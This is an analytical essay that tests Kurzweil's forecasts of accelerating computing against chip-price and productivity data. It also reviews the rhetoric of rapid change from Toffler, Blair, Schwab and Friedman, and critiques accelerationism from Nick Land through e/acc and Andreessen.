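The chips of 2023 fell short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of 150 to 300, and those of late 2025 by a factor of 600 to 1,300. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two, and the comparison otherwise favors Kurzweil because it uses peak speeds and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Under his formula, chips would have reached the late 2025 level in 2016 or 2017.

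The growth rate is a more serious problem for Kurzweil's formula than the level. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. These three years of data might mislead, because there was almost no improvement until the middle of 2024 and then roughly a doubling in a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. But a longer comparison gives about the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which buyers began to receive in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, whereas Kurzweil's formula predicts a gain of nearly 800 times.

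The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew by about 51% a year between 1940 and 2001, according to the rates that Pplware reports, so AI chips are improving at about the average pace of the last century. The growth looks exponential, but there is no longer evidence that the growth rate is itself rising exponentially. At 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second between 2036 and 2038, a fairly small miss for a forecast made in 2001. It will not buy the computing capacity of all human brains until the 2090s.

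The slower rate of 49% a year also weakens Kurzweil's argument that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power hardly mattered. He argued that if the brain did a thousand times more computing than he thought, this would delay his forecast by only nine years, and a factor of a billion would delay it by about 24. At 49% a year, the delays would be 17 and 52 years. He made a bolder forecast in an interview with ACM Ubiquity (2006), saying that information technology doubled in power every year and would improve a billion-fold in 25 years. Doubling every year for 25 years gives only a 34-million-fold improvement, his own formula gives about 70 million, and 49% a year gives about 21,000.

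The evidence is much more favorable to Kurzweil when progress is measured by what computers can do rather than by how many calculations they perform. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and finds that it has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents a question. Better hardware explains only a small part of this drop. Most of it must come from better software, cheaper ways of running models, and competition between companies. Kurzweil always meant to include every kind of ingenuity, not just smaller transistors.

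Even so, the finding does not restore the double exponential. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it to 32% two years later. Models may also have trained for the tests, and good scores are not the same as useful work. *The Price of Progress* (2025), using a similar method, finds that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten a year, but that running the most capable models has become more expensive. Kurzweil's charts, which track what a fixed $1,000 buys, leave out this second trend. The omission matters because companies pool far more money than that. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, buyers spent about $60 billion on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, enough to match half a million to a million human brains by Kurzweil's estimate.

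### Milestones, knees and the complexity brake

For the time before computers, Kurzweil relied on lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, in which the gaps kept shrinking. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, had compiled similar data but rejected Kurzweil's conclusion. Modis assumed that all milestones were equally important, so shorter gaps meant faster change. He found that an S-curve fit his milestones better than an exponential and that the rate of change had already peaked, so change should slow from then on. The choice between the two curves depends heavily on the last few milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge because they are recent.

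Kurzweil defended the milestones on the grounds that many independent lists show the same pattern. But everyone who compiles such a list remembers recent events in more detail than distant ones. If people remember steadily fewer events the further back they look, the gaps between listed events will shrink towards the compiler's own time, as they would have for a historian in 1700. The milestones are therefore much weaker evidence than the record of computers, which is based on dates and prices rather than on what people remember.

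Kevin Kelly objected that on an exponential curve the singularity is always near. Kurzweil often wrote of the "knee" of the curve, where growth suddenly seems to explode, but an exponential has no such point. Where the bend appears depends on the scale of the chart, so people at any date can draw one that shows them just before it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he meant something like the event horizon around a black hole, beyond which it is difficult, though not impossible, to see, and that he had never meant a point of infinity. This clarifies the term "singularity", but it makes the date depend on how much change people can follow, which cannot be determined from the curve alone.

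His own date of 2045 came from a different calculation. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it as an extrapolation of hardware progress combined with a guess at how much computation would transform society. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil assumes that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. The machine intelligence added in a single year would then be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Kurzweil gives no particular reason for placing the break in history at a billion rather than a thousand or a trillion.

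In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the forecast on the grounds that hardware as powerful as the brain is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways to get that software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none was likely to succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain would require science to accelerate hugely, but they expected progress to slow because of a "complexity brake". In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it gets harder as knowledge grows.

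In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. His main argument, which he had already made in 2001, was that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome. The genome holds about a billion bytes, or only about 100 million without the repetition, which was roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Much of the brain must therefore consist of the same patterns repeated many times. This is a good reply to the idea that every circuit is unique, but a weaker one to the complexity brake, because a compact design can be very hard to understand. Kurzweil himself wrote that experience makes the brain more than ten million times more complex than its initial design.

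Events have supported Kurzweil's conclusion and part of Allen's reasoning. Nobody has a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, and the swarms of blood-cell-sized robots that Kurzweil expected to scan it from inside by 2030 do not exist. AI advanced anyway because engineers trained large neural networks on vast amounts of text, an approach that falls under what Allen and Greaves called creating something from scratch. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling route, but he also proposed training neural networks to read, and his prediction that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s was nearly accurate.

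### The dates and their author's lifetime

Critics have also suggested that Kurzweil's dates reflect his hopes. The Maes–Garreau law, which Kelly named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, holds that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the latest date at which they could still live to enjoy it. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers expected this to become possible near the end of their natural lives. Kurzweil's 2001 essay leaves him open to this criticism because it ends with a section called "Plan to Stick Around", in which he tells readers to look after themselves a little longer so that they can see the Singularity.

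In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict technological breakthroughs will arrive just within their own lifetimes. They did not find this pattern in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, as older forecasters did not choose earlier dates to fit their shorter life expectancy. Forecasters of all ages most often predicted human-level AI within 15 to 25 years. This casts doubt on such forecasts in general but not on Kurzweil's, because he has kept the same dates as the years have passed. He will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so he is likely to live to the later date only if medicine advances as he expects, though a personal motive would not make his forecasts wrong.

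*The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, keeps both of his main dates: 2029 for a machine that matches human intelligence and 2045 for the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of such predictions, sets these dates beside his earlier failed forecasts. In 2001 he expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. The 2024 book postpones that point to around 2030, and only for the most diligent and best-informed people. It keeps the 2045 date even though the 2005 calculation depended on a hardware curve that was later missed.

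### Losing control and staying human

Kurzweil thinks people cannot stop technological change from accelerating. In 2001 he wrote that it will become too fast to follow and "will literally get out of our control", and that the idea of having a hand on the plug is an illusion. His reason is economic. Tens of thousands of projects are making machines slightly more intelligent, and each step pays for itself. His own speech-recognition company could sell last year's version of its product for only about a quarter of the price of the current one, and could not give away the version before that. He argued that people would have to abolish capitalism and every trace of competition to stop the advance.

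Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies that the arrival of superhuman machines is inevitable and its date nearly fixed. He does not claim that anyone in particular must get there first. He finds great consolation in the form the change would take. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect people's brains to machines, and by the second half of the twenty-first century there would be no clear line between the two. "Our civilization will remain human", he wrote, because even its machines would descend from human designs. For people who chose to stay as they are, the new minds would act as "transcendent servants".

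Kurzweil's reassurance has two gaps. First, machines descended from people may not share their aims, and calling the machines human does not settle how they will treat anyone. Second, the merger has to come soon enough. Kurzweil expected the tools for joining brains to computers to be ready by about 2030, around the time machines reached human level. Machines have advanced quickly while the robots in the bloodstream remain an idea, and if the order stays that way, people will face superhuman machines before they can merge with them. Bess objects more generally that Kurzweil treats history as an acorn growing into an oak and lacks a sense of tragedy, given how near the world came to nuclear war in 1962. Kurzweil did call the Singularity the goal of our civilisation, though he insisted that he based his forecasts on economic incentives and not on destiny.

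Kurzweil's clearest statement of what people can still choose came in an argument with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because their products could copy themselves and a small group or even one person might unleash them. He called for relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the American decision, a generation earlier, to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same.

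Kurzweil usually took Joy's side against people who said such machines were a hundred years away, but he rejected Joy's remedy of giving up a whole field. He said this would deny treatment to millions of sick people, be economic suicide for any company or country that tried it, and, as Yudkowsky had also argued, leave the work to the least responsible people. He added that nanotechnology is the result of a general trend towards smaller devices, so there is no single programme to cancel.

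The history of biological weapons partly supports both men's views. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then secretly ran the world's largest programme, as Kurzweil would expect. But most governments did give them up, and the Soviet programme needed the resources of a superpower. The world is probably safer than if every major army had gone on making them openly, so even incomplete relinquishment can be worthwhile.

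Kurzweil accepted "fine grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline of the Foresight Institute, founded by Eric Drexler, under which nanotechnologists would not build devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also favoured requiring any self-copying machine to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so that its owners could cut it off. He relied on regulators, technical defences and police surveillance to handle the remaining risks. He compared the threat to computer viruses, which people had once expected to destroy the networks but which defensive software had kept to a tolerable nuisance. He admitted that computer viruses seldom kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his argument, because society would respond far more seriously to a lethal threat. The comparison still leaves out that users can restore a damaged computer from a backup,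 so defenders can fail at first and learn from it.

Kurzweil's economic argument has the same problem as Vinge's, because competition strong enough to defeat a ban would also defeat a guideline that raised its followers' costs. He must think that a narrow rule would cost them little enough for regulators to enforce it, but that judgement depends on the particular costs and governments involved and does not follow from the law of accelerating returns.

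## Accelerating change in business and political speech before the AI boom

For decades before the AI boom, politicians, executives and journalists argued that change was fast and getting faster, so workers, firms and governments had to adapt. This claim is milder than Kurzweil's because it doesn't depend on superhuman machines or a date for the singularity, though later speakers borrowed his word "exponential". It is also easier to check, because if whole economies are changing faster every year, economic statistics ought to show it.

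### Alvin Toffler and the disease of change

In 1965 the American journalist Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. In his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock*, he compared it to the culture shock of a traveller abroad, but noted that the traveller can go home. He thought that people who studied change focused too much on its direction and too little on its speed.

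His explanation resembles Kurzweil's law. People put a new idea to use, it spreads, and its spread gives others new ideas, so technology "feeds on itself". People can also combine each new machine with existing ones. Ten machines allow about a thousand combinations, and twenty allow about a million. But most combinations are useless and somebody has to find the good ones, so the number of possibilities is a poor guide to the pace of invention.

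Toffler's best evidence was about how soon inventions reach people. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute found that electrical appliances introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years to reach peak production. Appliances introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television and the electric frying pan, took an average of eight years. The comparison exaggerates the change. Young finished the work before 1970, so he could not have observed a delay of much more than ten years for an appliance from the late 1950s. Makers of the older appliances also had to wait for American homes to get electricity, which only about a third had in 1920.

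Toffler was wrong about economic growth. Output in the rich countries was doubling about every fifteen years, and he added that "the doubling times are shrinking", which would make growth faster than exponential. The doubling times have lengthened instead. The American economy is now about four and a half times its 1970 size, but would be about thirteen times that size if it had kept doubling every fifteen years.

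Toffler called technology a "great, growling engine of change", but he blamed its speed on a lack of control rather than on any law of history. For much technology, he wrote, "no one is in charge". He thought it would be stupid and immoral to give up technological progress while most of humanity was poor. But he wanted governments and companies to screen major inventions before releasing them, and to ask how each would affect the environment, society, people's values and the pace of change itself. If the likely effects were bad enough, he proposed, a public agency could go to court to delay an invention or ask for a law against it.

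Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. Its first director was Emilio Daddario, a former congressman whose proposal for such an office Toffler had supported. The office could advise but not block anything, and Congress closed it in 1995. The speeches and books that later made Toffler's argument popular left out his more radical idea, that a society could choose how fast to change.

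### Tony Blair and the seasons

The British prime minister Tony Blair drew almost the opposite lesson from the same premise. Blair (2005) told the Labour Party conference in Brighton on 27 September that the world was "fast forwarding to the future at unprecedented speed". He mentioned the iPod, the fax machine that had seemed a wonder a few years earlier but was already out of date, and the father who photographs his newborn baby on his phone and sends the picture round the world in seconds. But his main subject was globalisation. He said that China and India had low labour costs, could import any technology they needed and were attracting capital from a pool that had doubled in ten years.

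To people who wanted to stop and debate globalisation, Blair replied, "You might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer." In his account, nobody in particular drove the change. He described a changing world that was indifferent to tradition, where opportunities went to those who were "swift to adapt, slow to complain". Governments could not keep competition out with tariffs, subsidies or regulation because, he said, the dam had burst years ago. They could prepare people for it, and Blair listed what he was doing: more money for schools, twice the science budget, reformed university funding, and childcare from eight in the morning to six at night. This left politics a good deal to decide about how to respond to globalisation, but not whether it should happen.

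Governments made globalisation, so it is not much like the seasons. They negotiated the trade agreements, lifted the controls on moving money abroad and admitted China to the World Trade Organization in 2001. Blair knew this, because in the same speech he promised to press for opening rich countries' markets to the poorest at the trade talks that December, and he defended strict controls on immigration. A minister who can open a market or limit the movement of people decides how fast globalisation comes and in what form.

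His claim is easier to defend if he meant only that Britain could not stop it alone. A middle-sized trading country that shut out foreign competition would lose export markets while factories elsewhere carried on without it. Britain could still have refused and accepted the lost trade, as it later accepted a loss of trade when it left the European Union's single market. The acceleration did not last, since world trade has stayed at roughly the same share of world output since 2008.

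### Klaus Schwab's fourth industrial revolution

Klaus Schwab founded the World Economic Forum, which brings political and business leaders together every winter in Davos. Schwab (2016) argued in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* that the world had begun a new industrial revolution after those of steam, electricity and computers. In his account, artificial intelligence, robotics, gene editing, 3D printing and other technologies were improving together and building on one another. He thought this revolution differed from earlier ones partly in its speed, since it was "evolving at an exponential rather than linear pace".

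He did not specify what was growing exponentially, and earlier industrial revolutions were not linear. His clearest figures were about adoption. The spindle, the emblem of the first industrial revolution, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, whereas the internet "permeated across the globe in less than a decade". But he had just noted that four billion people, more than half the world's population, lacked internet access. A technology can reach nearly every country quickly but take much longer to reach most of the people there.

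The book also contains forecasts for 2025 that overestimated how fast the world would adopt new technology. The Forum had asked more than 800 executives and experts who worked in information technology which of 21 technological milestones would happen by then. Of these, 78% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads. The actual number is in the thousands, in a country with well over 250 million cars and trucks. More than half expected a tenth of the world's economic output to be stored using blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin, but the actual share is nowhere near that.

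Schwab took two positions on human agency. He wrote that technology is not an outside force over which we have no control, and that people need not choose between accepting it and rejecting it. But he also wrote that momentous change was coming "inevitably", and that companies should no longer ask whether it would disrupt them, only when and how. World Governments Summit's *Short-term future* (2016) quotes him telling officials that the revolution was "coming like a tsunami", a comparison that implies people cannot control it.

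The two positions are consistent if the technologies are certain to arrive but their form is still open. Schwab wanted governments, businesses, universities and civil society to agree on common values and use them to steer the revolution. Because he gave this task to everyone, it is hard to tell who would be responsible if nobody did it. He also proposed nothing as specific as Toffler's screening agency.

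### Thomas Friedman and Astro Teller's graph

*New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman gave the argument its most popular recent form in *Thank You for Being Late* (2016). He argued that technology, globalisation and climate change were all accelerating at once and driving one another, and he called the three together "the Machine". In a talk about the book, published by the Carnegie Council under the same title (2017), he said that each would look like a hockey stick on a graph.

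His account of technology relied on Moore's law, though he conceded that the time chips took to double in power had lengthened from 24 months to about 30, adding "Never mind". That change cuts the growth rate from 41% a year to 32%, so the trend behind his claim of acceleration was itself slowing. He also compared exponential growth to a car pulling onto a motorway, but a car that accelerates steadily gains the same amount of speed every second, which is linear growth.

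Friedman dated the turning point to 2007, the year of the iPhone and the Kindle. According to an editor's note to the talk, several of his other examples belong to neighbouring years, such as Google's purchase of YouTube in 2006 and the launch of the programmers' site GitHub in 2008. He explained that nobody noticed the change because the financial crisis arrived a year later, and what he called social technologies, such as regulation and political reform, froze just as the physical ones took off. He thought many people were lost in the gap between the two.

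WorkingNation's *Thomas Friedman* describes a graph that Astro Teller, the head of Google's experimental laboratory X, drew for Friedman to compare how fast people adapt with how fast technology changes. The line for people climbs slowly and steadily. The line for technology starts below it, curves upward and crosses it, and Teller marked the present just after the crossing.

Neither line on Teller's graph has a defined unit. He labelled the vertical axis "rate of change", but no scale measures both technological progress and human adaptability, so whoever draws the graph can make the lines cross in 1900 or 2100 by stretching one of them, much as Kurzweil's critics could move the knee of his curve. Teller estimated that a new technology now took five to seven years to spread and change the world, while people took ten to fifteen to get used to it. These figures are guesses, and it is unclear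 what they describe, since someone can learn to use a smartphone in an afternoon while a parliament argues for a decade about what the phone may record.

Observers also seem to place the crossing near their own time. In 1970 Toffler quoted the British social scientist Geoffrey Vickers, who warned that change was accelerating while people's ability to respond to it was not, and that society was nearing the threshold at which it would lose control. This is the crossing in Teller's graph, described 46 years earlier.

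The graph makes more sense as a picture of institutions than of human beings. Laws, courts, schools and regulators follow their own schedules, and a product can reach millions of users between one parliamentary session and the next. Legal writers call this the pacing problem, which the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front defines as the idea that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. For institutions, both lines on the graph can be measured in years. Uber reached Europe in 2011, for example, and the European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that it was a transport company and not just an app.

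The example does not show that the lag is growing. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, in *Recurring Dilemmas*, finds that lawyers have complained of failing to keep up with technology over railways, in vitro fertilisation, computers and the internet. She traces the complaint to a few kinds of recurring problem, such as doubt about how an old rule applies to a new practice, or a rule that now covers too much or too little. Congress began to regulate railways in 1887, more than fifty years after they first appeared in the United States. Six years for Uber was quick by comparison, and institutions may be speeding up too.

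Friedman's remedy was to help people adapt faster, mainly through lifelong learning. His model was the telephone company AT&T. It told its workers each year what skills they would need and paid up to $8,500 a year towards the courses if they studied in their own time. Workers who did so got the first chance at new jobs, and those who preferred not to got severance pay. Friedman also put great faith in towns like the Minnesota suburb where he grew up, whose residents trusted one another enough to cope with upheaval, and he contrasted them with politicians who wanted to shut change out. On this view people can choose how well they adapt to change but have little say over the change itself. Toffler, by contrast, had wanted to slow technology where it advanced too fast.

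### Faster adoption and slower growth

The speakers were right that new technologies spread faster than they used to. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, followed fifteen technologies across 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. It estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter delays for newer technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), by Comin and Martí Mestieri, found that the delay fell from about 120 years for the spindle to less than ten for the internet. But it also found that poor countries had fallen further behind rich ones in how intensively they used technologies after adopting them, which is how the internet could spread across the globe, as Schwab described, while four billion people went without it.

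Productivity, the amount that an hour of work produces, did not grow faster to match. Schwab himself reported that American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year between 1947 and 1983 and by 2.6% between 2000 and 2007, but by only 1.3% between 2007 and 2014. The slowdown coincides with the takeoff that Friedman dated to 2007. Schwab suggested that statistics miss the value of free or very cheap digital services, and that the gains from the newest technologies had yet to arrive.

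The first suggestion can explain only a small part of the slowdown. Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, calculated that the slowdown had reduced US output by at least $2.7 trillion a year, far more than any estimate of what free internet services are worth to their users. Productivity also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used digital technology more heavily.

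A better explanation is that each advance now takes more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of productivity in the American economy by the number of researchers, adjusted for their pay. This measure of research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, or by half about every thirteen years. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Toffler had cited two signs of acceleration: 90% of all the scientists who ever lived were then alive, and the number of scientific journals and articles doubled every fifteen years. But these figures measure research effort, and the economy needed the extra effort just to keep growing at the old rate.

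Adoption can speed up while growth slows down. Suppose that inventors come up with one useful invention a year, and that each raises output by 1% when people adopt it. Whether adoption takes 50 years or ten, people adopt one invention a year, so output grows by 1% a year. Cutting the delay from 50 years to ten lets people use 40 more inventions, which raises output by about half, but only once. If good ideas then get harder to find and each new invention adds only 0.5%, growth will halve, even though people adopt each invention 40 years sooner.

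Workers and governments could find this combination harder to handle than either boom or stagnation. New products reach their industries with less warning, while the economy produces less extra income to compensate the people who lose out.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computing would soon make the whole economy accelerate without limit. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), first circulated in 2015, he argued that whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can replace other things people buy and other inputs firms use in production.

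A sector whose productivity grows by 30% a year adds 1.5 percentage points to economic growth if it accounts for 5% of spending. If its products become cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to make up for it, its share might shrink to 2%, and it would then add only 0.6 points. Overall growth would increasingly depend on slow sectors such as housing and care. On the production side, firms must be able to replace workers with computers and software easily enough for machines to take over more and more of the work. Otherwise, the shortage of workers will hold back output however cheap computers get.

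Nordhaus turned this into seven tests of whether a singularity was near:

| If it were near | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending would shift towards the goods that computing makes cheap | It did not, because people did not buy enough extra to offset the lower prices |
| Productivity growth would speed up | It was slowing down |
| Nearly all income would go to owners of capital and little to workers | Capital's share was rising, but would need about a century to get there |
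| Capital goods would quickly become very cheap | Apart from computers, their prices fell slowly |
| The stock of capital would outgrow output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
| Computers and software would make up most of the capital stock | Their share was rising, but would need more than a century |
| Wages would grow faster and faster | They were growing slowly |

The last test is consistent with the expected fall in workers' share of income. In Nordhaus's model, each worker has ever more machines to work with and so produces more, and wages rise rapidly even as total wages become a tiny share of the economy.

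Five tests failed outright and the other two put a singularity around a century or more away. These results are good evidence that the economy was not already moving smoothly towards one when Schwab and Friedman were writing. They are much weaker evidence against an abrupt change, such as Good's intelligence explosion, which could begin in a laboratory before it affected wages or the capital stock. The data also predate the AI boom.

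### Productivity since the AI boom

More recent productivity figures are better, but economists disagree about why. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that American productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from AI. He thinks that measured productivity follows a J-curve after a major invention, because firms first spend heavily on retraining people and reorganising work, and the benefits come later. Similarly, electric motors did little for factory productivity until owners redesigned their buildings around them decades later.

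Other estimates are more modest. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from *The Economist*, put growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average of about 2%. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* starts from a higher measured rate of roughly 2.5% but argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for changes in working hours and in how intensively firms use their equipment, both of which vary with the business cycle.

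Companies' spending on AI is easier to see than its effect on productivity, but its contribution to growth is easy to overstate. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. In very rough terms, he thought this extra growth might have made up for about half of the boom's contribution, which would leave AI responsible for a little under half of the growth in those six months.

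In March, IMF (2026) still left open whether the investment was a short-lived bubble or the start of a lasting productivity boom like that of the 1990s. Productivity data from after data-centre construction slows can settle the question, because Brynjolfsson's J-curve predicts that growth will stay fast if firms are collecting the gains from AI.

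## Accelerationism from Nick Land to effective accelerationism

Toffler, Blair, Schwab and Friedman took rapid change as a fact and asked how people should cope with it, whereas accelerationists want more of it. Accelerationism began among philosophers arguing over Karl Marx and now has followers among the investors and engineers who build AI.

The critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" as a critical label in 2010. He was describing French thinkers of the 1970s, chiefly Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. In a passage reproduced on Monoskop, an online archive, Noys explains that the French thinkers wanted to crash through this barrier by making capitalism more extreme, on the principle of "the worse the better". Marx had reasoned the same way in 1848, when he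 told an audience that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the revolution. The word comes from Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light*, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia*. Violent extremists, many of them white supremacists, instead use it to mean the attempt to bring down society through terrorism.

### Land's runaway process

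The British philosopher Nick Land kept the idea of accelerating capitalism but dropped the goal of revolution. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017) contrasts negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. Land thinks unrestrained capitalism works by positive feedback, in which commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and each drives the other faster. In his view, the process has no purpose except its own growth, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

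Land's most original point is that if events keep speeding up, the time available for each decision shrinks, although people assume they will always have as much as they used to. Eventually institutions can't finish deliberating before the facts have changed. Land therefore suspects that any public debate about acceleration begins too late. This resembles the pacing problem that legal writers describe, except that Land thinks society can never catch up.

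Land gives no growth rates or dates, so his claim is hard to test, but some evidence counts against it. Productivity growth in rich countries has slowed, whereas a runaway process should speed up. Governments can also still act quickly when they are frightened enough, as in spring 2020, when they shut down much of the world economy within a few weeks. Land could call this one of the "partial compensations" that he admits occur under capitalism. But if these keep occurring, his claim describes only what would happen without them.

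### The left-wing manifesto

In 2013, Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek tried to reclaim acceleration for the left in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS*, where they accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that capitalism moves fast but always within the same limits, while real acceleration would also involve steering. They think capitalism now holds technology back, because companies fight over patents and sell slightly better versions of the same gadgets. The economist John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930 that people would eventually work three hours a day, but work has instead spread into the rest of their lives.

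Williams and Srnicek would keep the factories, networks and software that capitalism has built but use them for common ends, with computer models to plan the economy. They admire Project Cybersyn, an attempt to manage Chile's state industries by computer under the socialist president Salvador Allende. They want to combine "The Plan", a central authority under collective control, with "The Network", in which people improvise locally. To get there, they propose new institutions to develop ideas, popular control of the media, and an alliance of workers in insecure jobs. They insist that technology is necessary but will never save anyone without political action.

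This leaves people more to decide than any other version of accelerationism does, but the planning is a problem. Williams and Srnicek blame the failure of Cybersyn and similar Soviet experiments on the politics and computers of the time. That is fair for Cybersyn, which a military coup ended in 1973 after about two years, but Soviet planners had decades to make planning work. Williams and Srnicek also want to define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", rather than by voting or debate. Without such procedures, it is hard to see how citizens could tell the planners that a plan had gone wrong.

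Land replied that nobody can separate technological acceleration from capitalism, because anything that reliably speeds society up is by its nature capital. This makes his claim true by definition. The American moon landings were a planned government programme with a deadline, but by his definition they would count as capital if they reliably sped society up. His observation that left accelerationism had mostly turned back into ordinary socialist politics by 2017 is more convincing.

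### The physics of e/acc

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, kept Land's view of capitalism but is far more cheerful about it. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, some of whose members want to restrain advanced AI. Its best-known voice, "Beff Jezos", is the online name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked at Google and founded the chip company Extropic. In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), the second also a pseudonym, set out the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their argument runs as follows:

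1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into entropy, or disorder. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. The universe therefore favours, exponentially, futures in which matter has become better at it.
2. Living things are good at this because they copy themselves, so evolution is a special case of the principle.
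3. Intelligence is a faster version, because it lets organisms find useful patterns within a lifetime.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources. Capitalism sends resources to the useful ones, so capitalism is also a form of intelligence.
5. A system adapts best when it contains a lot of variety. Central control suppresses variety, and planners' models are too simple for a chaotic economy.
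6. People should therefore help the process along, following the "will of the universe" towards a "technocapital singularity".

The word "exponentially" in the first step comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

The left side compares the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. ΔS is the total entropy produced, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces entropy of 10k is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. But Jezos and bayeslord need to compare different futures with each other, which also requires knowing how easily matter can reach each one. Thermodynamics favours the conversion of diamond into graphite at room temperature, yet diamonds last for billions of years because the energy barrier to conversion is high.

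Producing entropy quickly also does not require intelligence. A wildfire can turn the energy stored in a forest into heat within days, far faster than the animals living there could. Even if the principle held in general, it would not favour intelligent civilisations over fires.

The fifth step relies on Fisher's theorem from genetics, which says roughly that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. The analogy works for restaurants, where most new ventures fail and others can learn from the survivors. It fails if one bad experiment could destroy the whole population, because more variety then means more chances of that happening. Different laws are also a kind of variety. Jezos and bayeslord like the idea of many small states with competing rules, and a country with strict AI rules would add to that variety. Their argument therefore counts against a single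 rule for the whole world, but much less against regulation in general.

They also say openly that the process need not preserve human beings. They claim no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to move into other materials in order to reach the stars. They dismiss the fear of "zombie" machines, which would be intelligent but have no inner experience, because they think conscious minds would outcompete such machines. They offer no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether consciousness gives a machine any advantage. If they are wrong, humanity's successors might spread across the galaxy without experiencing anything.

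### Andreessen's loops

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, gave these ideas a much wider audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land and lists him as a "patron saint" (*In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, The Spectator). But Andreessen reverses Land's view that the machine uses people, writing that it "works for us".

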